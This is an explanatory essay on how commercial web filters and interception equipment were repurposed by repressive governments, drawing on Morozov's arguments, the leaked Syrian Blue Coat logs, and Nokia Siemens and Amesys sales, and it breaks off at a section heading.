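# From internet filters to language models: what the censorship record tells us about AI surveillance of dissidents

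## What did Morozov argue about the internet and repressive governments?

In the 2000s and 2010s, repressive governments censored and watched their citizens partly with technology built for other purposes. Secret police read social networks and blogs, where users had published their own opinions and friendships. Censors bought commercial filtering products that companies had developed for schools and offices. These products are hardware or software that blocks web pages by address, keyword or category. Both practices are examples of repurposing, which means using a tool for censorship or political surveillance when its makers built or sold it mainly for something else.

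Security services and their contractors now use language models on dissidents' communications. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can read, classify, translate, summarise and write text and code on instruction. Some are hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers and are used through accounts that the supplier can monitor and close. Others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the supplier can't monitor their use.

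The record of internet censorship is the obvious guide to how governments might use language models to monitor dissidents. Much of the argument over how to interpret that record goes back to Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer and the best-known critic of the belief that an open internet would weaken repressive governments.

### The optimism of 2009 to 2011

When Iranians protested after the presidential election of June 2009, Western commentators spoke of a "Twitter revolution", and the US State Department asked Twitter to delay planned maintenance so protesters could keep using it. On 21 January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, gave a speech that made internet freedom a priority of American foreign policy. Morozov, in *Texting Like It's 1989*, a chapter of his book *The Net Delusion*, pointed to the speech's Cold War language. Clinton warned of "a new information curtain"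 and compared blog posts to samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet dissidents copied and passed around. Morozov thought anyone who took these metaphors seriously would conclude that breaching the "virtual walls" was enough to doom authoritarian rule.

An older idea, the "dictator's dilemma", supported the optimism. According to this idea, a government had to choose between censoring the internet, which would hurt its economy, and allowing it, which would weaken its political control.

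Morozov had been an optimist himself. From 2006 to 2008 he worked on Western-funded projects that promoted blogging in the former Soviet Union, before quitting. In *How dictators watch us on the web*, an essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, Morozov (2009) explained his doubts with a story from Minsk. After the government crushed the protests that followed the 2006 election, young Belarusians used a community on the blogging service LiveJournal to arrange flash mobs, where they ate ice cream or read newspapers together in public. Western admirers celebrated the tactic, but the police were reading the LiveJournal page too. They began to arrive before the participants, took photographs, and used these along with the protesters' own online pictures to identify them. The Belarusian KGB interrogated many of them, and soon only the most committed turned up.

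Iran's state-owned news agencies did something similar on a larger scale. Morozov and Myers's *The Net Delusion* (2011), the transcript of a New York talk that shares its title with the book, describes how they collected protesters' photos and videos from sites such as Flickr and YouTube, republished them with unidentified faces circled in red, and asked readers to report anyone they recognised.

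### Why visible censorship is a poor measure of control

Morozov published *The Net Delusion* in January 2011 and gave the most compact version of its argument that April in the essay *Whither Internet Control?* (Morozov, 2011). He wrote that internet control includes both censorship, which violates free expression, and surveillance, which violates privacy. A social network makes it easier for people to speak, but it also makes more of their private lives public. Someone who looks only at censorship will count a new social network as a gain for freedom and overlook how it helps the police monitor its users.

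Filtering is also the easiest form of control for outsiders to document. Groups such as the OpenNet Initiative could assess it country by country, and few governments wanted to be compared to China and its "Great Firewall". Morozov argued that governments were therefore trying less visible methods. One was the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with artificial traffic until it fails. Because websites also fail for many innocent reasons, the victim may be unable to prove there was an attack. Other methods included paying people to post pro-government comments, provoking splits inside online communities, and steering users towards domestic email and search companies that the state could pressure.

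Governments also handed censorship work to volunteers and companies. Saudi Arabia's internet commission employed only 25 people on censorship in 2008, because citizens sent it about 1,200 reports of offensive links a day. If a government could no longer censor a blog, it could still jail the blogger.

Morozov's claim that control was moving out of view is plausible but hard to test, because data on hidden methods will always be scarce. He conceded that there were few reliable figures on politically motivated attacks. His good collection of cases is enough to show that hidden methods existed, but not how common they were relative to other methods.

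### The labour limit

The 
part of *The Net Delusion* most relevant to language models is about staff time. Morozov quotes a senior KGB officer on what it took to bug one Soviet apartment. One team watched the target's workplace, a second watched the spouse's, and a third set up observation posts on the floors above and below. About six people then went in, moved a bookcase, cut a square out of the wallpaper, drilled a hole, put the bug inside and glued the paper back, and an artist airbrushed the spot. Somebody then had to listen. The KGB did not have the staff time to do this to everyone who looked suspicious, so it kept its bugs for well-known, high-priority targets, which gave most people some protection.

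Digital communication made both stages of surveillance easier, collecting people's data and analyzing it. Morozov illustrates collection with the story of Pavel Lyashkovich, a first-year student in Minsk. In 2009 two KGB officers surprised him with how much they knew about his opposition contacts, then opened his page on a Russian social network, where well-known activists had listed him as a friend. In the past, the KGB had tortured people to learn about such connections.

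On analysis, Morozov argued that the police could search for words such as "democracy" or an opposition leader's name and skip the rest. A keyword search finds the offending sentence first and then its author, whereas the Stasi picked a person and then looked for a crime. Morozov thought this also removed a human weakness. Officers who spent months listening to a dissident sometimes came to sympathise and warned the dissident about a coming search, but they would not grow attached to someone they knew only as a database entry.

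Morozov takes his figure for the labor saved from TRS, a Chinese data-mining firm, whose marketing manager told the *Financial Times* in 2009 that the internet police now needed one person where they had needed ten. This is a sales claim, so it may be exaggerated. Morozov doubted that the other nine had lost their jobs. He guessed that they had moved to analytical work, connecting the fragments that the machines had gathered, which would mean the police used the labor saved to watch more people.

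Morozov admitted, though, that the limit had not disappeared. Dissidents could easily encrypt messages, and tools such as Tor, which relays web traffic through volunteers' computers, could hide what they were browsing. People also produced far more text than any police force could process, so activists might use a new online meeting place for a few months before anyone noticed. A misspelling or a metaphor could easily defeat a keyword search. He suggested that police could narrow the search by watching the people whom other users reposted most. Police were still short of people with the time to read and understand messages, and this is the shortage that a language model could ease.

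### Open platforms and products for sale

Morozov wrote mainly about the mining of open platforms such as LiveJournal, Facebook and the Russian network on which the KGB found Lyashkovich. Users of these platforms supply the information themselves, and the police may need nothing more than a browser. People who cite Morozov often conflate this with the sale to states of filtering products and related equipment, which can log a user's requests as well as block them. Other researchers did most of the work of documenting that trade. The difference matters in practice because a sale involves a seller, a contract and usually a machine, any of which an investigator or regulator can pursue, while a police officer reading public posts leaves none of these.

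Morozov also discussed the second kind, especially in 2011. His April essay discusses deep packet inspection, which examines the content of network traffic as well as the addresses it travels between. He argued that Western governments worried about cyber-crime might make the practice more common and respectable, and so lower its price for governments such as Iran's, which already relied on European suppliers. The book makes the same argument about the software that American intelligence agencies and Wall Street banks were buying to search large bodies of data. Morozov wrote that without limits on such technologies everywhere, the West was "indirectly abetting the work of the secret police in China and Iran".

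In September 2011, Morozov made the charge in a *New York Times* op-ed, which the Freeman Spogli Institute announced to Stanford readers in *Political repression 2.0*. Nextgov's *The Democratization of Repression* (2011) quotes him calling for tighter restrictions on the surveillance industry at home and a second look at how much of this technology Western states needed. In *Marriage from Hell*, his slides for a talk to hackers in Berlin that December, he named the needs of American law enforcement as the market's "one major driver". He argued that even when Western police used the tools properly, the tools ended up on a secondary market. The slides also mention Blue Coat and Websense, two American makers of filtering products.

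Suppliers usually defended themselves by saying that they sold Iran or China the same technology they sold to democracies. Morozov's accusation rests on the same fact. The disagreement is over what would happen if Western demand shrank. Nextgov reasonably objected that Western restraint might only delay the technology's development elsewhere. Only a few countries could build an F-15 fighter, so withholding one had an effect, but many states and even hacking groups could build surveillance software. Morozov's own slides partly support this objection. They describe Huawei's local subsidiary offering "intelligent" video surveillance in Belarus, and in them he concedes that bans work only if they are global. He still thought that bans could raise the costs.

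### The critics and Morozov's replies

Morozov started the dispute with Clay Shirky, an American writer on social media and his first serious opponent, by calling him the man most responsible for confusion on the subject. Shirky based his case on the information cascade, which the political scientist Susanne Lohmann had used to explain the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989. In a cascade, a small group protests and the state does little. People watching learn that protest is fairly safe, and some of them join. More cautious people then learn the same from the next crowd. Phones and social media spread this information faster.

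In *The net advantage*, Shirky conceded that his book had described how citizens coordinate but had left out the new counter-moves that visible protest offers a regime; "I stand corrected," he wrote. He also accepted that events in Belarus had supported Morozov's argument. But he held that a state that reacts late either loses or does itself ruinous damage in winning, and that cameras and connectivity increase that damage. Iran, for example, had shut down communications to stop the protests, and a modern economy can't run without phones.

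Morozov answered that governments had learned to be more selective. Belarus and Moldova, for example, switched off mobile coverage only around the rallies, which did little harm to the economy. In Iran, he said, six months of digital mobilisation had left a harsher government in place. He asked what protesters gain from the power to organise if governments gain an equal or greater power to identify and arrest them. Shirky had no conclusive answer, but Morozov had no way of measuring which power was greater. Both men were also arguing from a crisis that was still going on.

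Within weeks of the book's publication, protesters brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. *Morozov vs.(?) Tufekci at the US Naval Academy* (Zuckerman, 2011) reports an April 2011 debate in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compared two Tunisian protests. In 2008, when fewer than 28,000 Tunisians were on Facebook, the government put down a protest in a mining region by surrounding the town, removing the journalists and arresting the trade unionists. Two years later, when the country was approaching two million Facebook users, the government tried nearly the same thing in Sidi Bouzid, but this time the videos got out and the protests spread faster than the state could respond.

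Morozov objected that an anecdote could not show technology to be a key factor. Tufekci replied that she was making the weaker claim that it was significant, not that it was sufficient. Two cases, two years apart, can't settle their disagreement, but her explanation does reveal a gap in the labour argument. Software may let the police read much more, but it doesn't give them more officers to surround a town.

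Zuckerman concluded that Morozov had softened his position. In a comment under the post, Morozov replied that he had never argued that technology favours dictators, only that it is not *bound* to favour activists. His book supports this account. In a passage that Johnson and Morozov return to in *Future Perfect's Steven Johnson, Evgeny Morozov Debate Social Media*, he wrote that the internet will enable liberation and oppression simultaneously, and that only a close study of the local context can tell which will prevail. *Prospect*, however, ran his 2009 essay under a line calling the web "a boon for bullies", and the Internet Governance Project's *What is Evgeny Morozov trying to prove* (2011) held Morozov himself responsible for readers who took away that message. The same review complained that he greatly overstated the number of cyber-utopians and blurred two meanings of "internet freedom":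 a US foreign policy, and a principle about how far states should control what people do online. Slee (2011), in *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)*, thought complaints about theory and nuance missed the point of a book written quickly to meet a political need.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow made the best technical objection. In *Morozov's Net Delusion*, Doctorow (2011) wrote that scrambling a message is vastly easier than unscrambling it without the key, so a poor group with old computers can keep a secret from every secret police force in the world. The technology does favour dissidents in that respect. Morozov had already partly answered this in his book by pointing out that encryption is no help against a program that records keystrokes or a camera behind the user's chair. It also does nothing to hide a public friends list. Doctorow is right about encrypted messages, but most of Morozov's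 cases involve information that people had not encrypted.

### What Morozov said about artificial intelligence

In 2011, Morozov argued that AI could offer governments a way out of the dictator's dilemma. A government that had to block the same sites for everybody would hurt its economy. It could avoid this if it could tell people apart by what they read and who their online friends were. A banker who reads the *Financial Times* and knows only other bankers could visit any site, while someone with links to five well-known activists could visit only government-run sites. In the April essay, he wrote that a scheme that could "marry artificial intelligence and basic social-networking analysis" would be extremely powerful. His example of a first attempt was Green Dam, software that China wanted on its computers in 2009. It checked for banned words and also analyzed what the user was looking at,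 but the analysis was poor. By his account, it treated pictures with too much pink as pornography.

In a review titled *The Net Delusion*, the political scientist Farrell (2011) admired the attack on Washington in Morozov's book but called the idea of using advertising technology to pick out likely dissidents "fantasy". Farrell argued that the technology could not be tuned finely enough to do this, and that information theory would always prevent anyone from separating one dissident's voice from a crowd of thousands. The first claim fairly described the advertising tools of the time, but the second covers all future technology, and Farrell gives no derivation for it.

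Morozov's remarks on AI predate today's language models and mostly concern using it to decide what to block and to recognise faces. His December 2011 slides describe automated face recognition, video analysis and some data-mining tasks as "far from perfect" and dependent on a great deal of academic expertise. Because the work relied on academics, he proposed that university review boards weigh the geopolitical consequences of such research before approving it.

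## How does a tool that blocks web pages also watch people?

To block a page, a filtering product has to read the request for it, and it usually records the request too. An office that buys a filter to keep staff off gambling sites also gets a record of what its staff read. A government that installs the same product at a national internet provider gets that record for everyone who uses the provider. The public evidence rarely shows whether the police ever consult it. Repressive governments also bought equipment designed for eavesdropping, and the best evidence of arrests concerns that equipment.

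### One request, step by step

A filter on a national network is usually a middlebox, a device that sits between users and the wider internet and can inspect, log, block or alter their traffic. Many middleboxes are proxies, which fetch pages for users and pass them back. An office administrator can set every browser to send its requests to a proxy. A "transparent" proxy doesn't need this setting because it intercepts requests as they leave the network, without the user noticing. *Censorship in the Wild* (Chaabane, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2014) found that Syria ran its Blue Coat proxies this way.

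When a user clicks on a link, the proxy takes the page's address from the request and looks up its category in the vendor's database. The web is too large to sort by hand, so vendors use software. *Planet Netsweeper* (Dalek, Gill and colleagues, 2018) quotes the Canadian company Netsweeper's claim to have categorised more than 10 billion addresses and to categorise another 22 million a day. Its categories include "Gambling" and "Job Search", but also "Political", "Religion" and "General News". The customer chooses which categories to block.

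When the database has no entry for a page, one such device, described in Citrix's *URL Categorization*, queries the vendor's online service. It doesn't wait for the reply. It treats the page as uncategorised for the moment and stores the vendor's answer for the next person who requests the page. The vendor therefore also receives some of the addresses that people on the network are trying to visit.

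The customer can add its own list. Symantec's *No categorization for one or more websites* explains that, under one setting on Blue Coat's devices, a page that matches the customer's list gets its category from that list, and the device doesn't check the vendor's database.

Tests in Burma in August 2011 suggest how the vendor's categories and the customer's list work together. *Behind Blue Coat*, a brief by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, reports that the country's main internet provider blocked 500 of the 1,669 addresses tested. Citizen Lab then looked up how Blue Coat had categorised each address. The provider had blocked 326 of the 330 addresses tested in ten of Blue Coat's 82 categories, including pornography, email and "proxy avoidance". It had not blocked news sites as a category, but it did block Mizzima, an independent Burmese news site based in Thailand. Citizen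 Lab thought administrators had probably added Mizzima by hand. It couldn't rule out a different filter with similar categories, but if it was right, a category list written for ordinary customers did most of the blocking and the censors only had to add their political targets.

Once the proxy has a category and a rule, it fetches the page, blocks it or redirects the user. Some users see a notice explaining the block, while others see only what looks like a timed-out connection. Even the notice can carry personal data. Dalek and colleagues identified Netsweeper's notices partly by their long web addresses, which can contain the user's name and IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the network), as well as the page the user wanted.

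### What the log contains

Last, the proxy writes a line in its log. The invented entry below uses some of the fields in Broadcom's *Main HTTP and HTTPS access log fields required for optimal performance* and adds the browser field. Broadcom now owns the Blue Coat product line.

```
2011-08-03 08:14:52 203.0.113.25 s.haddad DENIED "Blocked sites"
search.example/?q=friday+protest social.example /Revolution.Page
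?ref=ts "Firefox/5.0 (Windows NT 6.1)"
```

| Field | Value | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 2011-08-03 08:14:52 | When the user was online |
| Client IP address | 203.0.113.25 | Which connection made the request; the provider's records can link it to a subscriber |
| Username | s.haddad | Who was logged in, if the network requires a login |
| Filter result | DENIED | That the proxy refused the page |
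| Category | "Blocked sites" | Which rule the page fell under |
| Referring page | search.example/?q=friday+protest | Where the user came from, here a search and the words typed into it |
| Host and path | social.example /Revolution.Page | The exact page the user wanted |
| Query | ?ref=ts | Further details in the address; on a search site, the search terms |
| Browser | Firefox/5.0 (Windows NT 6.1) | The user's software, which helps to separate people who share a connection |

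A home user doesn't normally log in to a proxy, so the username field in a national provider's log may be blank. But the devices can record other identifiers. Broadcom's list of available fields includes the username reported by RADIUS accounting, which providers use to track subscribers' sessions, and cookies, the small identifiers by which a website recognises a returning browser. When someone posts a message through a web form, the main log records the number of bytes sent but not the text.

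Vendors built logging into filters for ordinary reasons. If a teacher complains that the filter has blocked a harmless site, the administrator needs to see which rule blocked it. Netsweeper's *Using the Request Logs Page* presents the log as a troubleshooting tool. By default the log lists allowed requests as well as denied ones, and an administrator can search it for any word. One sample search in the guide is for a group called "Grade_10". The guide also recommends displaying columns for client name, workstation and screenshots. Schools wanted to know what particular pupils were doing, and the same features can monitor adults.

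Security auditors want logs too. A checklist on STIG Viewer (2020) for the ProxySG, Blue Coat's main proxy, requires administrators to log web traffic with at least the client's IP address and username, to establish who did what. Logging is still optional, since customers must switch it on for Blue Coat devices, according to Juniper's *Enabling Access Logging*. A state could filter without keeping a record of its users, but it would be giving up a feature that came with the product.

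### Why finer blocking needs closer inspection

Some kinds of blocking involve very little surveillance. A provider can alter its domain name records, which translate site names into IP addresses, so that a site's name leads nowhere. It can also discard all traffic to a particular IP address. Dalek and colleagues note that neither method normally needs extra equipment. But users can get around altered records by changing a setting, and blocking an IP address may also block many unrelated sites that share it.

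In 2011 the Syrian government wanted to block pages more precisely. Chaabane and colleagues write that it had allowed access to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that February, and they suggest that a complete ban could have caused unrest. A proxy that blocks a few opposition pages but leaves the rest of Facebook open has to examine the full address of every Facebook page anyone requests. Censoring more narrowly therefore requires a state to inspect more of the traffic of people it doesn't want to censor.

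Besides reading addresses and contents, deep packet inspection can examine features such as the size and timing of successive packets, the small units in which data travel. A device that uses it can often identify an application from these features even when it can't read the message. Dalek and colleagues give the example of a provider that blocks WhatsApp voice calls but not WhatsApp text messages.

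Encryption hides most of what the sample log entry reveals. When a browser uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, a proxy can't read the path, the query or the page. According to Cisco's guide to its web proxy, a transparent proxy shows the destination's IP address and port number (which indicates the type of service) before decryption. Sometimes the site's name is also visible. The log still records when a particular connection contacted a particular service, which may be enough to interest the police if the service is popular with dissidents.

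A proxy can also break the encryption by posing as the website. It decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again before sending it on. To do this, it has to give the browser a substitute for the site's certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity. Broadcom's field list calls these substitutes "forged certificates". An employer can set office computers to accept them, but a government can't easily do this to every home computer. Browsers that haven't been set up this way normally show a warning.

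In Syria the problem barely arose, because HTTPS made up only 0.08% of the traffic in the leaked logs. Chaabane and colleagues mention a report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the Syrian telecom ministry had used this technique to attack the encrypted version of Facebook. The researchers found no clear sign of the attack, though the proxies may have kept encrypted traffic in separate logs that did not leak. The French site Reflets.info went further, claiming that Syria blocked secure logins to chat services and that the authorities had already stolen users' passwords. Its tests could show that secure logins failed, which would have exposed the passwords, but not that anyone collected them.

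### Nine days of Syrian logs

Telecomix, a hacktivist group, released the logs in October 2011. They came from seven Blue Coat proxies on the network of the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The proxies had reached Syria through a distributor in Dubai despite American sanctions. Earlier researchers had mostly studied censorship by requesting pages and seeing which ones failed. The Syrian logs also contained the requests that censors had let through.

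Chaabane and colleagues analysed all 600 gigabytes of logs, which contain 751 million requests. The logs cover one proxy for three days in July 2011 and all seven proxies from 1 to 6 August. The proxies allowed 93% of requests and censored just under 1%. Most of the rest failed because of network errors. The 1% figure understates how often the proxies blocked people, because one successful visit to a page can generate dozens of requests for images and scripts, while a blocked visit generates one.

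Blue Coat's category database played almost no part. The category field held only a default value and a custom label, "Blocked sites", which the Syrian operators had applied to certain Facebook pages. The other rules were also their own:

- They blocked at least 105 domains completely, including Skype, the video site Metacafe and the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat*.
- They blocked a number of Israeli networks by IP address.
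- They blocked any address containing one of five keywords: "israel", "proxy" and the names of three tools for getting around censorship.

The word "proxy" accounted for 54% of all censored requests. Much of this blocking was accidental. Facebook's "Like" button, for instance, used addresses containing the word, so the filter blocked the button on pages that had nothing to do with politics. Deliberate blocking of Facebook pages was far less common, and it was incomplete. The proxies blocked 1,461 requests for the "Syrian Revolution" page but allowed 891, because the rule matched only certain versions of its address.

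To protect users, Telecomix had removed their IP addresses before publishing. For 22 and 23 July, however, it replaced each address with a scrambled code that stayed the same, so the researchers could follow individual connections without identifying them. By combining the code with the browser description, they counted about 147,800 users on one proxy, of whom 2,319, or 1.6%, had at least one request censored. About half of these people had made more than 100 requests, compared with 5% of everyone else. The researchers attribute this to heavy users being more likely to trigger the block on the word "proxy" by chance. Police who treated every blocked user as a suspect would therefore have flagged many people who simply used the internet a lot.

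The allowed requests reveal much more. The researchers matched the logs against public lists of Tor's relays and found about 95,000 requests to 1,111 relays, with a peak on 3 August, a day of protests. The proxies blocked only 1.4% of them. Tor concealed which sites these people visited, but the logs recorded that they had used Tor. Other users looked in Google's cache for copies of blocked pages, including the "Syrian Revolution" page. The proxies let nearly all of those requests through and recorded them too.

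The logs also include about 38,600 users of BitTorrent, a system for swapping files directly between computers. Their requests identified files only by code, but the researchers recovered the titles of 77% of the files from public indexes. They found 2,703 requests for UltraSurf, one of the tools whose name the filter blocked on the web. The filter had logged these requests even though the users got around its blocking.

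Chaabane and colleagues published only aggregate figures, but anyone with the original files could have listed the IP addresses behind these requests. Subscriber records could then have linked many of those addresses to names. We can't tell from the logs whether the Syrian security services did this. The researchers cite reports that Syrians censored themselves to avoid arrest and that a pro-government "cyber-army" tracked dissidents on social networks. Those reports fit Morozov's description of police reading public pages, but neither links an arrest to a proxy log.

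### Equipment built to listen

Lawful interception equipment, by contrast, was designed for surveillance. It is built into phone and internet networks so that authorities can tap named users, nominally under legal process, and democracies require it. Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture of Finland's Nokia and Germany's Siemens, defended its business in Iran on these grounds in June 2009, days after the Iranian election protests began. In its statement, *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran* (2009), the company pointed out that the United States and every EU member state required networks to have this capability. It said it had supplied Iran with the means to monitor only local voice calls, and had sold it no deep packet inspection or web filtering.

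Nokia Siemens had sold two things that are easy to confuse. The first was a tapping function inside the network, which EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran* calls "passive" because somebody has to instruct the equipment what to intercept and where to send it. The second was a product called the Monitoring Centre, which the authorities used to monitor the calls. Index on Censorship's *Nokia Siemens aiding Iran phone monitoring* (2009) reports that the company confirmed selling a Monitoring Centre to Iran Telecom in the second half of 2008.

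The European Parliament "strongly" criticised Nokia Siemens Networks in a resolution of February 2010 (Fildes, 2010, *MEPs condemn Nokia Siemens 'surveillance tech' in Iran*). That September, in answer to questions from Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer and Nobel peace laureate, the company acknowledged credible reports that Iran used communications technology to suppress political activity (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Clarification on Nokia Siemens Networks' business in Iran*). It said that it had stopped all work on monitoring centres in Iran in 2009 and sold that business, but it went on selling the tapping function.

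The sale to Iran is documented, and the seller itself found the reports of political surveillance credible. Linking the equipment to particular arrests requires inference. Iran arrested many protesters in 2009 and had equipment that could listen to their calls, but it also had informers and photographs of people whom its news agencies had asked readers to identify. Neither the resolution nor the company's admission establishes which of these led the police to a given person.

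Investigators have more evidence about Libya. In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract with Muammar Gaddafi's government for technology to intercept communications and process and analyse the data. Two human rights organisations filed a criminal complaint in Paris in 2011, after the uprising against Gaddafi had begun. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* reports that five Libyan victims joined the case in 2013 and testified before the investigating judge, and that a sixth testified in 2015. It also describes dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services that came to light in March 2016 and reportedly show that the services used Amesys's technology extensively to track, arrest and torture opponents.

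In 2021 the judges indicted Amesys and four people for complicity in torture. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the indictments of the company and two executives but dismissed those of two employees. An indictment in France is a formal step within an investigation. As of April 2025 there had been no trial, and no court had ruled on whether Amesys shares criminal responsibility for the torture. The complainants are the League of Human Rights and FIDH. In a statement published by FIDH, the League said it hoped for the first French trial of a company for complicity in torture. Testimony and the security services' own files make Libya the best-documented case of a surveillance product leading to an arrest.

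### Did filtering lead to monitoring, or did states buy both?

On this evidence, states that wanted to eavesdrop mostly bought separate equipment. Syria did so even though its proxies were already recording web traffic. Citizen Lab's *Planet Blue Coat* refers to press reports that implicated equipment from another American company, NetApp, in a Syrian surveillance system, and Chaabane and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Syria invested $500,000 in surveillance equipment in late 2011. A plausible reason is that proxy logs cover no phone calls and little of what people write to each other. The logs have also become less informative since 2011, as most websites have adopted encryption.

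Filtering added a record of people nobody yet suspects, which a wiretap does not provide. If someone comes under suspicion in October, the police can look up what that person read in August, provided the operator has kept the logs.

A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need almost 24 years to get through the 751 million requests in the Syrian files. Software can quickly search them for a Tor relay or the name of a Facebook page, but only if someone already knows what to look for.

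## How did filtering products reach repressive governments, and what stopped the supply?

Software companies first sold web filters to parents, schools and employers. The same software works on a national provider's network, and in 1997 the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig warned that blocking tools could spread to that level. This had happened by the time Noman and York (2011) wrote *West Censoring East*, a report for the OpenNet Initiative. They counted nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa whose internet providers had used American or Canadian filters to block political and social content. Together, those countries had more than 20 million internet users.

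| Product | Maker | Where the OpenNet Initiative found it |
|---|---|---|
| SmartFilter | Secure Computing, an American company that McAfee agreed to buy in 2008 | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Tunisia, Sudan, the UAE (Etisalat), Qatar (before its switch to Netsweeper) and, in 2005, Iran |
| Websense | Websense, United States | Yemen (YemenNet), reported in 2009 |
| Netsweeper | Netsweeper, Canada | Qatar (Qtel), the UAE (du) and Yemen (YemenNet), by January 2011 |
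| Squid | Free software, with funding from the US National Science Foundation | Syria (Inet, Teranet and Zad) |

Vendors often bundled filters with virus protection, so a provider could acquire a censorship tool when buying network security. The same product could serve different purposes. In India, Tata Communications used Netsweeper to let customers block sites for themselves, while the state telecom company BSNL ran all its traffic through the filter to comply with government content rules.

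Filter makers took different positions on selling to governments that censor. Netsweeper told telecom companies that its product could satisfy government rules "based on social, religious or political ideals". Websense had a written policy against selling to anyone engaged in government censorship, with an exception for schemes to block child pornography or minors' access to pornography. When the OpenNet Initiative found Secure Computing's SmartFilter on Iranian networks, and Iran's government confirmed it, the company said it had sold no licences there and that the providers were using its software illegally.

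Customers were paying largely for a subscription to a database of categorized websites, which the filtering companies kept updating. SmartFilter's database covered more than 25 million websites and Websense's more than 26 million, each in over 90 categories. But Noman and York found that the filters covered Arabic content less thoroughly than English and missed many of the local opposition's websites. Internet providers added those by hand, as Burma's probably did.

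This limits what a supplier can achieve by pulling out. If it stops sending updates, the old categories keep working, but the filter gradually misses more new websites. If it refuses support, faults go unrepaired. Even without both, the customer can still block every opposition site it has added itself. The supplier can stop the software from working altogether only through an expiring licence or some other remote control. Squid, which Syrian providers used to block opposition websites, has no vendor to pull out, because anyone can download it for free.

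### Websense cuts off Yemen

In 2009 the OpenNet Initiative reported that YemenNet, the state-run internet provider, was using Websense to block sex education and privacy tools as well as pornography. Websense identified what it believed were the subscriptions involved and announced that August that it had stopped their database downloads.

A year later YemenNet blocked the OpenNet Initiative's own website as a "Proxy Anonymizer". The site offered no such tool, but Websense's database listed it under "Proxy Avoidance". About ten days after the researchers confirmed the block, Websense reclassified the site as "Educational Institution", and soon after, people in Yemen could open it again.

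YemenNet also blocked York's personal website as pornography, shortly after York published a 2010 post about filtering sexual content. Websense listed the "www" version of the address as a sex site but had no entry for the version without "www", and YemenNet blocked only the listed version. Noman and York inferred from the first case, without claiming proof, that updates were still arriving in August 2010. Websense could only cut off the subscriptions it had identified, so it may have missed some.

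YemenNet was using Netsweeper by January 2011. It isn't known whether Websense's decision to cut off Yemen prompted the change. But Yemen had a working commercial filter before the cut-off, a year after it, and in 2018, when Dalek and colleagues found Netsweeper blocking media websites there.

In Tunisia, by contrast, the uprising ended political filtering in January 2011. No vendor had withdrawn. The new authorities kept filtering content they considered indecent.

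### Blue Coat's devices in Syria

After the Syrian logs leaked, Blue Coat spokesman Steve Schick at first said that the company "does not sell to Syria" and did not allow its partners to sell to embargoed countries. On 29 October 2011 the company acknowledged to the *Wall Street Journal* that 13 of its devices were in Syria. They were among 14 it had shipped to a distributor in Dubai, believing that the final customer was Iraq's Ministry of Communications.

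The devices had been sending automatic status messages to Blue Coat's servers, but the company said it did not monitor where they came from. Outsiders had found more devices than the company admitted to. Reflets.info identified at least 15, and Citizen Lab found others at four more addresses on the Syrian network. Around 18 October, someone changed the names of several machines listed as "BlueCoat" on a public Syrian monitoring page, which looks like an attempt to hide them.

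Blue Coat then announced that it had stopped supplying updates and support. It said that the devices could no longer use its category database and were "operating independently", and that it had no "kill switch" to turn them off.

In July 2012 Citizen Lab tested whether the cut-off was real. Its researchers registered new web domains and gave each the same page for a proxy service that gets around censorship. They submitted some of the domains to Blue Coat, which classed them as proxy sites within a day. Five days later these sites still opened through a Syrian connection. The researchers visited other domains only from Syria, to see whether the Syrian devices would report them to Blue Coat. Two weeks later the company had categorised none of them.

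The second result is better evidence that the devices had lost contact with Blue Coat. Syria's operators barely used the company's categories in 2011, when they still had access to them, so the submitted sites might have opened even if the devices were still receiving updates. Citizen Lab similarly noted that the network it tested might not block proxy sites as a category.

The cut-off probably did little to help Syrian users, because the operators had written their own rules and a device "operating independently" could keep applying them. This is an inference, since the 2012 experiment didn't measure how much of the web Syria blocked.

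Syria was also a small part of the company's market. In a survey that ended in January 2013, Citizen Lab found 61 ProxySG devices and 316 PacketShapers, a Blue Coat product that identifies and controls traffic by application, worldwide. Of these, 11 ProxySGs and 50 PacketShapers belonged to governments or internet providers in countries known for censorship, surveillance or other human rights problems. The 11 ProxySGs were in Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The 50 PacketShapers were in 19 countries, including China, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela.

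A device on a network isn't proof of censorship. Lebanon, for example, had a PacketShaper but no history of internet filtering. Still, the survey shows that the Syrian scandal could have changed little, because most of these countries were under no American sanctions and Blue Coat could legally sell to them.

American companies might have had real influence if they had acted together. The five companies that analysts named in 2012 as leaders in the market for this kind of product were all American. But Netsweeper, a Canadian company, had already replaced American filters in Yemen and Qatar.

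### A supplier that stayed

Netsweeper kept selling its filtering product despite years of bad publicity. By April 2018, Dalek and colleagues had found the product on networks in 30 countries. They looked closely at ten countries that had systemic human rights concerns and where the product appeared to filter traffic for a national consumer internet provider: Afghanistan, Bahrain, India, Kuwait, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia, Sudan, the UAE and Yemen. The product blocked religious content in Bahrain and political campaigns in the UAE.

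Some of this went beyond an ordinary blocklist. Netsweeper offered a category called "Alternative Lifestyles", which seems to have existed largely to block non-pornographic LGBTQ material, including the websites of HIV prevention organisations. Customers could also block all websites from a chosen country.

The company sold through branch offices in four countries, including the UAE, and through distributors in others. Government bodies in Canada, its home country, had helped it develop its exports, the same trade that researchers wanted Canada to restrain.

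Exposure made providers less open about using these products. In 2009, Saudi Telecom's notice for some blocked pages carried SmartFilter's name and logo. The code for du's and Qtel's notices once contained the address of Netsweeper's control panel. Noman and York found that providers were removing such traces, which made later suppliers harder to identify and embarrass.

### Sandvine's withdrawals

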